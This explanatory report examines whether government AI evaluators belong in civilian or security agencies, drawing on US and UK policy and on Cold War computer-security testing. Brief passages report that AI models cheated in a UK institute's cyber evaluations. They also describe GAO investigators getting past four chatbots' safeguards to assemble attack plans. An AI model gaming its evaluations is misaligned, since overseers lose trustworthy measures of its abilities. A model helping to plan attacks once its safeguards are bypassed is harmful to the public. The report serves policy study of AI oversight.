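# Civilian or Security Agency: Where Governments Place Their AI Evaluators

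## What do government AI evaluators do, and what does it mean to place them somewhere?

Several governments employ people to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a chemical weapon or breaking into computer networks. In the United States, the main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In Britain, it is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the science ministry. Both are in civilian departments, but much of what they test for is the work of soldiers, spies and weapons scientists, and people disagree about whether the testers should work for security agencies instead.

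CAISI opened as the US AI Safety Institute and took its current initials in June 2025. Since October 2026, press reports have referred to it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most documents about its work still use CAISI.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In pre-deployment testing, evaluators test a model before its developer releases it, under an agreement that gives them access. UK AISI tested over 30 models in its first two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

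### From access to report

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, gives a fairly detailed public account of the procedure. Models have changed a great deal since then, but the order of work it describes is still a decent guide to what any agency hosting evaluators would have to do.

Testers first need access to a model. The American and British testers rely on voluntary agreements for unreleased models, so they negotiate with developers over what they may see and for how long. CAISI signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. UK AISI wants, among other things, regular talks with the engineers who know the model best, the results of the developer's own tests, and a guarantee that the developer will not log the testers' questions. Developers of open-weight models publish the model files for anyone to run, but someone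 still has to run them. Hansen's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* describes NIST's search in early 2026 for companies that could set up such models quickly for CAISI and would not keep the data passing through them.

Next, the evaluators choose a threat and work out how it would unfold, which UK AISI calls risk modelling. For example, they might ask how someone could use a model's coding ability to attack critical infrastructure, and who that person would be. They then design the test around the answer. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read like an inexperienced person's, and UK AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems. The institute also noted that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might take them. A civilian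 tester therefore needs a way to obtain that information.

The tests themselves vary mostly in cost and realism:

- Question sets are the cheapest, since software can ask the questions and grade the answers.
- Agent tasks give the model tools and a longer job. A common format is "capture the flag", in which the model must find a hidden item in a target computer system.
- In red teaming, experts spend time with the model and probe how far it will go towards a harmful goal.
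- Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. They take so long that nobody could run one for every threat.

UK AISI runs its tests in tiers. The first is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, testers spend another week or two on manual work, and if they are very worrying, several weeks on full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study. Testing directly for the worst harms would itself be dangerous, so the testers use harmless substitutes and then have to show that these are good proxies.

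DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI, is a recent American example. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts curated the questions, and Scale withheld the data because models score misleadingly well on tests they have already been exposed to. Scale then tested roughly 30 models and reported accuracy of about 50% overall and 67% for the best model. Models that identified a question as dual-use, meaning the answer could serve good or bad ends, mostly answered it anyway. It is hard to say how worrying the 67% score is. Scale's research lead said the aim was to find out how much a model helps a novice, but the benchmark doesn't test novices, and UK AISI advises against making strong claims from automated tests alone.

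A model's first answer is often well short of its best. Testers try to get better answers through elicitation, which means rewording prompts, supplying software tools, letting the model try repeatedly or giving it extra training in the subject (fine-tuning). UK AISI cites research in which elicitation helped about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. It also found in mid-2026 that raising the usual limits on computing during tests changed both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. A hurried tester can therefore underestimate a model's capability and be falsely reassured. Testers can also overestimate it if they tune the model on the same tasks they later use to score it, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

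Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but open-ended answers reveal more. UK AISI has a language model grade open-ended answers against a rubric written by experts, and checks the grader against human scores. It also needs a baseline from people or other models to interpret a score. Cheating by models is another problem for scoring, and in July 2026 the institute reported it in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

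UK AISI drafts its report before testing starts, including the kind of headline claim it expects to make, so that reviewers have time to object. It sends the finished version to the developer before release. The public may see some or none of the report. UK AISI has explained that results often contain sensitive material, and for its first two years it shared them mainly within government and with AI companies.

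*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a successful test as a lower bound, showing that the model has at least the ability the task required. A failed test is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a better-informed tester might have succeeded. This asymmetry is largely why people want intelligence agencies involved.

### Why developers supply models without safeguards

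Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have helped. According to NIST, developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. UK AISI asks for the version customers will get, a "helpful only" version (roughly, one without the training to refuse), and the ability to switch safeguards on and off. Testers can then measure both the model's underlying ability and how much protection the safeguards add.

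Testing a model without its safeguards is useful even if no customer will ever use that version, because safeguards fail. In spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, covertly tested four widely used chatbots with their safeguards on. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that they got past the safeguards on all four in less than 12 hours and assembled attack plans that GAO judged largely viable. The exercise is good evidence that the safeguards are weak, but poorer evidence of what the models contributed, because the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, and GAO accepted that the trials were too few for statistical significance.

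The practice leaves evaluators with a more dangerous tool than the public can buy, together with notes on how to get the most out of it. UK AISI acknowledged in 2024 that evaluators' work might produce systems riskier than the ones they started with. It limits access to named staff who need it, and gives code names to companies and individual tests. An agency that ran its own cyber operations would face the same security problem and might also have a use for the tool.

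### The kinds of host

The host is the department or agency that employs the evaluators and directs their work. The candidates are very different institutions.

A standards body such as NIST develops measurement methods, usually with industry, and runs no intelligence or military operations. A science ministry funds research and makes technology policy. Britain's is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is UK AISI's parent according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), by the trade association techUK. A defence laboratory does scientific work for the armed forces, as the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) does for the UK Ministry of Defence.

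A signals-intelligence agency intercepts foreign communications. The American one is the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War. A nuclear-weapons agency looks after a country's warheads and the science behind them. In the United States that is the National Nuclear Security Administration. Its laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have classified facilities and deep knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for technologists considering government jobs. A central security secretariat coordinates ministries from close to the head of government. One example is France's General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which answers to the prime minister.

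### Four choices inside "placement"

It is tempting to treat placement as a single decision about an organisation chart. It bundles at least four, and a government can settle each of them differently. The United States did so in 2026, after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI security on June 2:

- Who employs the evaluators? For CAISI's tests it is mainly Commerce. Specialists from defence, energy, homeland security and health agencies lend their expertise through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group under CAISI's chairmanship that NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes.
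- Who holds the agreement with the developer? CAISI does, for the deals of May 2026.
- Do the tests run on classified systems? They can. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models will go through testing in classified environments; NIST's own wording is only that the agreements support it.
- Who decides what follows from a result? For cyber abilities, the NSA's director decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The order, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the job of building the classified benchmark to the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA. NIST is there to be consulted.

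A model might reach the government under a Commerce agreement, run on a classified system with staff from several agencies present, and receive its official label from an intelligence chief. Calling that arrangement "civilian" or "military" would reveal little about it.

A bill from November 2026 would divide the work differently. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Commerce would write the regulations, but developers would have to give the NSA access to their models and generally carry out its recommendations before deployment. Commerce would therefore lose most of its say over individual models.

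One part of government can employ evaluators while another directs them. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The following month, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, cited two anonymous former officials who said that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If those accounts are right, the evaluators' formal placement in Commerce doesn't reliably show who directs them.

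### Clearances and classification

Governments classify information according to the damage its release would do. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A security clearance makes a person eligible to see material up to a given level, usually after a background investigation. The person still sees only what the job requires. Agencies must also keep the material in dedicated rooms and on computers separate from ordinary networks.

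Classified testing requires vetting, which slows down hiring, and evaluators must get the model onto a closed system before they can ask it a classified question. A larger difficulty is that any result that gives away a classified question is itself classified, so the testers cannot simply publish it or send it to a developer whose engineers lack clearances. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the November bill, argued that outside testing organisations cannot replace government reviews partly because they lack clearances. Under the June order, agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who objected that the NSA assigns its label "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". In his reading, the labelling is compulsory even though handing over a model is voluntary.

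### The NSA's two missions

Placing evaluators in any security agency brings secrecy. The NSA is a special case because its two jobs can conflict. It collects foreign intelligence from communications and computer systems, and it protects American systems from the same kind of intrusion. Its director also leads US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in cyberspace. Horizon says the agency has one of the government's deepest pools of technical cyber talent. The NSA's AI Security Center belongs to the protective side, within a centre that works with defence contractors and industry.

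Suppose an evaluation at the NSA shows that a model can find a certain kind of flaw in widely used software. To protect users, the agency would obviously warn the software's maker, but to collect intelligence it might say nothing and exploit the flaw for as long as it lasts. The model itself raises the same problem, since both halves of the agency could use a system that finds flaws well. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reads the June order as telling agencies to assess how models might serve both defensive and offensive cyber operations. A government can reasonably want to know this, and the instruction does not show that anyone has used a test result offensively, but it does make that worry hard to dismiss. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's deputy director expressed an interest in August 2026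 in access to every model. OpenAI, among others, has argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluating.

Security agencies have expertise and classified threat knowledge, meaning secret information about weapons, adversaries or attack methods that shows testers what to look for. Without it, a civilian evaluator may run the wrong tests and pass a dangerous model. But some of the same agencies could use a finding, a method or the model itself in intelligence collection, cyber operations or military action, and a developer that expects this has a reason to hand over less. The disagreement over where to place evaluators is about how much of this knowledge a government can use in testing without also giving the people who run its operations a claim on the results.

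## What happened when governments chose hosts for computer security testing?

Governments faced a similar choice in the 1980s, when they began testing whether commercial computer products could protect secret information. The United States gave the testing to the NSA, and Congress then spent several years trying to stop the agency's authority from spreading across the civilian government. Later, governments also used private laboratories and, in Britain, a testing centre owned by the company whose products it tested.

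### The NSA's Orange Book evaluations

In January 1981 the Defense Department made the NSA's director responsible for its computer security. The agency opened a Computer Security Center the same year and later renamed it the National Computer Security Center. The military wanted computers that people with different clearances could share without anyone reading files above their level, and in the 1970s it had funded research and experimental systems toward that goal. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner 2015) traces the shift from that work to testing commercial products.

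The Center issued its criteria in August 1983. The criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of the cover, ranked products in classes. At class C2, a system had to control who could open each file and keep records for auditors. From B1 upwards, it also had to enforce classification labels, whatever a file's owner preferred. A1, the highest class, required mathematical evidence that the design obeyed the security policy.

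The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluation* (1988), a guide for companies, describes how an evaluation ran:

1. The company declared any foreign interests and sent a proposal covering its finances, its expected market and the product. The Center could refuse if the government had little use for the product or if it lacked the staff to test it.
2. The two sides signed an agreement. The NSA promised guidance and protection for trade secrets, and the company promised the information that evaluators would need.
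3. Evaluators studied the design, mostly on paper, and gave the product a provisional class. Only the Center and the company saw this report. A review board checked that the evaluators had applied the criteria consistently.
4. The company froze the design, and the Center publicly announced the evaluation. Evaluators then tested the product itself, in some cases by trying to break in, and compared it with every requirement of its class.
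5. The Center published a final report and added the product to its Evaluated Products List, which the company could use in its advertising.

Although the NSA was a secretive agency, it published the criteria and results of its testing programme. A rating applied only to the exact hardware and software that the evaluators had tested, and the Center warned that testing could not guarantee the absence of flaws. When a company updated a product, its own trained staff could certify that the changes had not weakened security, though at first only for classes up to B1.

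Companies complained mainly about time and money. Lipner calls the process time-consuming and costly for commercial vendors, and *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a retrospective blog post, describes it as very thorough and far too slow. Evaluations could take years, a serious problem when products were replaced so quickly. Windows NT 3.5 received its C2 rating in the summer of 1995, when Microsoft was already selling version 3.51. The rating covered only machines without a network connection.

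Companies earned most of their ratings in the lower and middle classes, and only a handful of products ever reached A1. *Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (1997) calls the history of the Center and the attempts to reach A1 "sometimes stormy". Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, recalls working on one product that never finished, a filter for passing email between classified and less classified networks. The developers expected the NSA to pay for the evaluation because it was the NSA's own project, but the agency was not set up to do so.

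The host's own needs also shaped the test. Chokhani (1992) described the Orange Book's criteria as focused on preventing disclosure of information and tampering with system resources. That focus suited an agency that guarded secrets, but it was much less useful to a bank, which might care more about whether its account balances were correct.

### A presidential directive widens the NSA's role

The Center initially served the Defense Department. On September 17, 1984, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, which extended the NSA's authority to civilian agencies. The directive made the NSA's director "National Manager" for the security of government telecommunications and computer systems. He would approve all security standards and run a central facility to evaluate and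 certify systems. The Commerce Department's National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, could issue computer security standards only with the approval of a steering group of senior officials.

There was a reasonable case for involving the NSA. Computers and telephone networks were merging, foreign spies could exploit both, and the NSA knew more than anyone else in government about protecting them. Civilian agencies were also doing badly on their own. GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, surveyed 25 systems at 17 civilian agencies in 1985 and judged every one vulnerable. Only five had even basic physical, technical and administrative safeguards. GAO welcomed the directive in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) as a positive step for information affecting national security. A few months later, it complained in *Computer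 Security Research and Training Act of 1985, H.R. 2889* (1985) that the White House had not divided responsibilities between Defense and the civilian agencies.

The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), its report on the bill that became law, records other objections raised in congressional hearings. Representative Dan Glickman objected to the process, noting that by calling the policy a national security directive, the White House could avoid the public notice and congressional oversight that a regulation would have needed. Defence and intelligence agencies held 12 of the 22 votes on the committee that wrote the operating policies, and a Defense official chaired it. Representative Jack Brooks, who had written the existing law on government computers, told colleagues that the NSA had a "tendency to classify everything".

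The directive covered "other sensitive information" as well as classified secrets, and the limits of that category were unclear. The Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) added to people's worries by defining it to include economic, industrial, agricultural and technological information, among much else. Raymond Kammer, deputy director of the Bureau of Standards, told Congress that the definition covered any data anyone would spend money on. The head of Mead Data Central, which sold online access to news and legal documents, feared that security officials would restrict commercial databases. The American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that the NSA had no public charter, so citizens would have no way to challenge its decisions. The White House withdrew the policy in March 1987.

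Banks had a more practical complaint. They protected electronic payments with the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher published by the Bureau of Standards. The NSA, an intelligence agency, had announced that it would stop certifying the cipher after 1988, and BankAmerica's witness said the announcement was already slowing work on secure payments.

Defence officials answered that civilians were in charge, since cabinet members sat on the steering group above the committee. Lieutenant General William Odom, the NSA's director, argued that a stronger Bureau of Standards would duplicate his agency's work and create two separate computer security programmes. This was a fair point about cost, and Kammer accepted that the NSA had technical skills the Bureau lacked and was unlikely to acquire. He still supported the bill, partly because it would settle who was responsible before the two agencies came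 into conflict.

Later disclosures suggest that the NSA helped bring about its new powers. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quotes a memo in which an aide to the NSA's director wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive and removed the Bureau from the role. A declassified CIA memo, *Update on Computer Security Legislation*, reports that the NSA was stalling on a bill to reverse the change, in the hope that Congress would run out of time.

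### Congress gives the standards to a civilian agency

The *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) made the Bureau of Standards responsible for government computer systems with sensitive but unclassified information. Classified systems, and those used for intelligence and military operations, stayed outside its authority. An earlier bill had failed at the end of the previous Congress. The Act passed the House in June 1987 and the Senate in December, and the president approved it on January 8, 1988.

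Congress wanted the Bureau to use the NSA's knowledge without taking its orders. The Act required the Bureau to draw on NSA technical guidelines to the extent that the Bureau judged them suitable for protecting sensitive information. The House committee explained that the guidelines would be advisory and that the Bureau could write different standards where civilian agencies needed them. The Secretary of Commerce would then issue the standards. The president could overrule the Secretary, but had to do so personally and notify Congress. The NSA also got at least one seat on a new advisory board and a chance to comment on each agency's security plans.

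The Act did much less to give the civilian side its own staff. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Act would cost the Bureau an extra $4 million to $5 million a year. It also assumed that the government would gradually recruit or train about 250 civilian employees to assess the technical protections in computer systems and teach others, at about $15 million a year. The NSA's Center estimated that the training took two to three years. In the meantime, anyone who wanted expert evaluation of a product still had to go to the NSA, where the Act left the Orange Book programme.

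### The memorandum of 1989

In late March 1989, less than fifteen months after the Act became law, NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum on how they would carry it out. Kammer, by then NIST's acting director, described the memorandum as a structure for discussing conflicts between national security and ordinary civilian concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times's *The Nation* (1989).

GAO thought the memorandum between NIST and the NSA gave away too much. Socolar (1989) described its terms to Congress that May in his testimony, *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*. A working group of three people from each agency would review technical methods for protecting sensitive information before they were made public. If the agencies could not agree on an issue within 60 days, either could refer it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce,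 and from there it could go through the National Security Council to the president. No action could proceed on the issue until it was resolved.

The NSA had no formal veto, but it could delay a NIST project by disagreeing with it, and NIST would then have to persuade more senior officials. The president could also block a standard before Commerce had issued it, without giving Congress the notice that the Act required. Socolar also objected that NIST had agreed to accept the NSA's product ratings without further evaluation, and that the memorandum listed research for the NSA to do but none for NIST.

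NIST defended the review by saying that it covered only proposed research, and that the NSA had persuaded it that some projects raised national security concerns worth discussing early. Socolar accepted that NIST might exercise strong control in practice, whatever the document said, but he worried that the NSA still seemed to have so much influence after Congress had tried to restrain it.

In practice, the agencies did work together, and NIST (1990) describes a joint team that reviewed civilian security plans in 1989. But GAO's *Computer Security* (1990) concluded that the government-wide planning process had limited impact. The reasons probably had little to do with which agency controlled the other. NIST (1991) told agencies that the Act and a new, classified presidential directive had clarified the division of work.

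Critics found better evidence in cryptography. In August 1991 NIST proposed a federal standard for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone had altered it, using an algorithm designed by an NSA employee. In 1994 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that NIST's memorandum with the NSA appeared to cede far more authority to the NSA than the Computer Security Act had envisaged. NIST's reliance on the NSA's expertise later did more harm. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had put a back door in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator in a NIST standard, and NIST had to withdraw the generator.

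None of this shows that the Act failed. NIST became the main author of security standards for civilian agencies, and Congress was still working on ways to improve its role in the House Committee on Science's *Computer Security Enhancement Act of 2000* (2000). But Congress had given the final decision to one agency while most of the people able to judge the technical questions worked for another. An agency in NIST's position can find it hard to reject advice that it lacks the staff to check.

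### Private laboratories take over the testing

A more direct remedy for the Orange Book programme's delays was to have private laboratories do the tests. In 1997 NIST and the NSA set up the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) to oversee these evaluations. The laboratories tested against the Common Criteria, an international standard that the United States, Canada and several European countries had developed to replace their national schemes.

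Under NIAP, a company chooses a laboratory and pays it. NIST's accreditation programme checks that the laboratory is competent, and government validators review the laboratory's work before NIAP issues a certificate. The government can therefore get more testing done without employing all the testers. In 1998 the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany agreed to recognise one another's certificates up to a certain level of rigour, so companies did not have to repeat the same evaluation in each country.

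However, a laboratory that depends on fees from the companies it tests has some reason to be lenient, which is partly why the validators are there. The process also remained slow for many products. GAO reviewed the partnership in 2006 and credited it with finding flaws that companies then fixed, but also reported that agencies could not always find evaluated products that met their needs, and that NIAP had trouble documenting how effective its work was. The scheme's certificates do not clearly show whether it made government computers safer.

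NIAP was designed to share the work between NIST, a civilian agency, and the NSA, an intelligence agency. NIST gradually withdrew from running it, and the NSA now manages it, though NIST still accredits the laboratories and NSA staff do not do the tests.

### The Huawei evaluation centre

Britain chose a more unusual host, the company that made the equipment being tested. Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied a lot of equipment for British telecoms networks, and the government worried that China could use it for spying or sabotage. In 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, near Oxford. Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. They examined Huawei's source code and equipment, with technical guidance from GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency.

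Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The following year the government created an Oversight Board, chaired by a senior GCHQ official and, after 2016, by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm. Other officials, British telecoms companies and Huawei also had seats. Outside auditors checked each year whether the testing centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, and the Board published annual reports from 2015.

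The early reports were mostly reassuring, but in 2018 the Board said it could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks from Huawei's equipment. Its 2019 report was harsher, describing serious defects in how the company wrote and maintained software and no material progress on the problems raised the year before. One of these, a very basic one, was that evaluators could not reliably reproduce Huawei's finished software from the source code, so they could not be sure that the code they had inspected was the code running in British networks. The National Cyber Security Centre thought Huawei's engineering was bad enough to leave openings for any capable attacker, though it did not think the defects were the work of the Chinese state. The 2020 report added that evaluators had found a vulnerability of national significance.

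Telecoms companies and Parliament learned from the reports that the problems were serious and persistent, though the reports left out the details an attacker would want. That is an impressive amount of disclosure for a body under GCHQ's supervision, especially since the company it was reporting on had a seat on the Board.

In January 2020 the British government allowed Huawei a limited part in 5G networks despite the Board's warnings. It reversed course that July, after American sanctions cut the company off from its usual chip suppliers and British officials doubted they could vouch for the replacements. Ministers banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and ordered them to remove what they had by 2027. Years of close inspection had produced good evidence about the products, but the change in the supply chain had more influence on the decision.

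### How far the precedents apply to AI models

A security agency does not have to test in secret. The NSA published its criteria and final reports, and a board chaired by a GCHQ official publicly criticised a major supplier. Both were assessing defences, so they could report that a product met or failed a requirement without explaining how to attack it. A finding that an AI model can help design a weapon is harder to publish safely. Developers also cannot study the classified cyber benchmark of 2026 in advance, the way computer companies could study the Orange Book.

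The NSA's two missions already conflicted in the 1980s, when the agency also ran a programme to collect reports of weaknesses in computer products. This precedent probably understates the temptation for a security agency to use what it tests for offence, because a capable AI model is useful in itself, while an Orange Book product was of little offensive use unless it had a flaw.

AI testers also face the problem of speed. Their tests are much quicker than an Orange Book evaluation, but developers often retrain their models or give them new tools, so a finding about one version may be weak evidence about the next. The old solution was to let a company's trained staff vouch for updates, which relied on the staff understanding how each change affected the security mechanisms. AI developers often cannot predict how a round of training will change a model's abilities, so their assurances would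 be less reliable.

Private laboratories could add testers, as they did under NIAP, but they work best when a government can write down what counts as passing. Computer security had written requirements, whereas AI evaluators are often trying to find out what a model can do at all, using methods that they revise between tests. Governments could reasonably accredit laboratories for settled tasks, such as checking whether known tricks defeat a model's safeguards. Accrediting them to test for a threat that only cleared staff may know about seems much harder.

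Companies also had a commercial reason to put up with the NSA. A rating helped them sell to the government, which was nearly the only customer for some of the most secure products. A leading AI company, by contrast, sells to hundreds of millions of people who will never ask for a government rating. If sharing an unreleased model is voluntary, the company may refuse access to a host that is slow or that it distrusts.

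The dispute between NIST and the NSA is the most directly relevant to AI evaluation, because it had little to do with the technology. Congress gave NIST, a civilian agency, the right to ignore the NSA's advice, and that right was most useful on questions where NIST had its own experts. Similarly, a civilian AI evaluator that borrows its weapons and hacking specialists could have full legal authority over a test and still be unable to tell whether the test's designers had left something out.

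## How has the United States divided AI testing between Commerce and the security agencies?

In October 2024 President Biden gave a civilian agency the lead on most AI testing and told the security agencies to supply what it lacked, much as Congress had done for computer security in 1987. President Trump kept the civilian testers, but in June 2026 he gave the main decision about cyber capabilities to the director of the NSA and withdrew Biden's instructions. The current division of work comes from several overlapping documents, and no agency is now clearly responsible for some of the jobs Biden assigned.

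### The memorandum of October 2024

The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25; Biden, 2024) divided AI testing partly by subject and partly by whether it needed classified information.

Commerce had the broadest job. Its AI Safety Institute at NIST, which later became CAISI, would lead voluntary, unclassified testing of models before release. The tests would cover risks including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", roughly the danger that a model would act harmfully on its own. The institute had 180 days to test at least two leading models, provided developers cooperated. It was also the government's main contact with the companies. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm the public, the institute would normally send the developer the finding and any advice on reducing the risk.

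The NSA got classified cyber testing. Its AI Security Center had 120 days to develop a quick, systematic way to test how much a model could speed up offensive cyber operations if misused. The Center had to coordinate with the institute, which would test for the same risk using unclassified material.

The Energy Department led classified and unclassified testing for nuclear and radiological risks, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration. Its testers could use restricted data, the legal category for secret information about nuclear weapons. The department was to finish its first evaluation of a leading model within 30 days of receiving it, testing the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning. Each year it would tell the president whether its findings called for corrective action.

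No single agency was responsible for classified chemical and biological testing. Energy, Homeland Security and the institute had 210 days to write a joint plan for it, in consultation with the Defense Department and others, and Energy was to start a pilot project with facilities that could run the tests. The plan had to consider how to keep anyone from mistaking the evaluations for "offensive capability development". The concern was sensible, because a government laboratory that checks whether a model can help design a pathogen may look to outsiders much like one designing a pathogen.

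Any agency that tested AI systems also had to send its results to the institute within 30 days, as far as classification rules allowed. But the institute had no say over models that the government wanted for its own national security work. The agency that planned to use such a model would evaluate it.

Most of these deadlines fell after Trump took office in January 2025, and the memorandum is poor evidence that anyone met them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day. He left the memorandum in place for more than sixteen months, until the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced it on June 5, 2026.

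### The TRAINS Taskforce and the change to CAISI

In November 2024, about four weeks after Biden issued his memorandum, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to help carry out the memorandum. The first members were the Defense Department, including its digital and AI office and the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 the group had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST. They jointly develop test methods, assess risks and conduct red-teaming exercises. Their work also covers subjects outside the memorandum's list for Commerce, including conventional military capabilities.

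CAISI chairs the group but does not command its members, which lend expertise and equipment while keeping their own missions. Some of those missions are very different from risk assessment. The Defense Department's digital and AI office, for example, exists to get AI into military use. The department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, and The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes the office's chief describing the mission as ensuring "decisive military superiority across every domain".

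Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint that "censorship and regulations" had operated "under the guise of national security". CAISI nevertheless kept the security work and would evaluate commercial systems, review foreign ones and coordinate with the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. It also stayed inside NIST and remained the industry's main contact for testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's web page under its latest name, still gives it that role.

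The change added to the centre's commercial duties. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list doesn't include dangerous capabilities, although CAISI was testing for them at the time. Commerce has a conflict of interest because it promotes the industry whose products it tests, though people usually worry about the NSA's conflicts instead.

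### The agreements of May 2026

CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). CAISI had renegotiated earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. It already had a framework with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major models before and after release. If that framework still held, CAISI now had agreements with five of the leading American developers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

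The new agreements also allowed testing in classified environments. Biden's memorandum had given Commerce the lead only on unclassified tests, so this moved CAISI closer to the work he had assigned to the NSA and the Energy Department. Software companies seemed comfortable with the change. Nextgov/FCW quoted Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, calling CAISI "the right institutional home" for this kind of work. He thought a strong role for the centre would also help international cooperation.

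### The dispute over an intelligence-community centre

National security officials were less satisfied. In April 2026 Anthropic had held back its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit software flaws that nobody knew about. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* describes the model as a major catalyst for White House discussions about testing.

The Washington Post article *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, broke the story of the dispute that followed. It reported that the administration was sharply split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a larger part in evaluating models, with Commerce officials on one side and national security aides on the other. An anonymous source called the dispute a "knife fight".

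Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, relays that the Post also reported a proposal by Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. He had proposed an evaluation centre in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. Within days of announcing its three agreements, CAISI took down the web page about them. The Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" from the White House. The removal suggests that Commerce was under some pressure, but the explanation for it, like most of the story, rests on anonymous sources.

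Uren thought the proposal made a lot of sense for hacking, which the intelligence agencies understand very well, but he opposed giving them all the testing. Developers also worry about models that could help make biological and chemical weapons, and the NSA is not especially expert in those. CAISI also had a head start in building up the people and equipment for testing. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking and cyber defence, but he also wanted Commerce involved.

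Himes and Uren could both be right, because an agency can have early access to a model without employing the people who test it for the rest of the government. The dispute was mainly about which agency should employ those testers, and Himes's point, though good, does little to support a new centre under the Director of National Intelligence.

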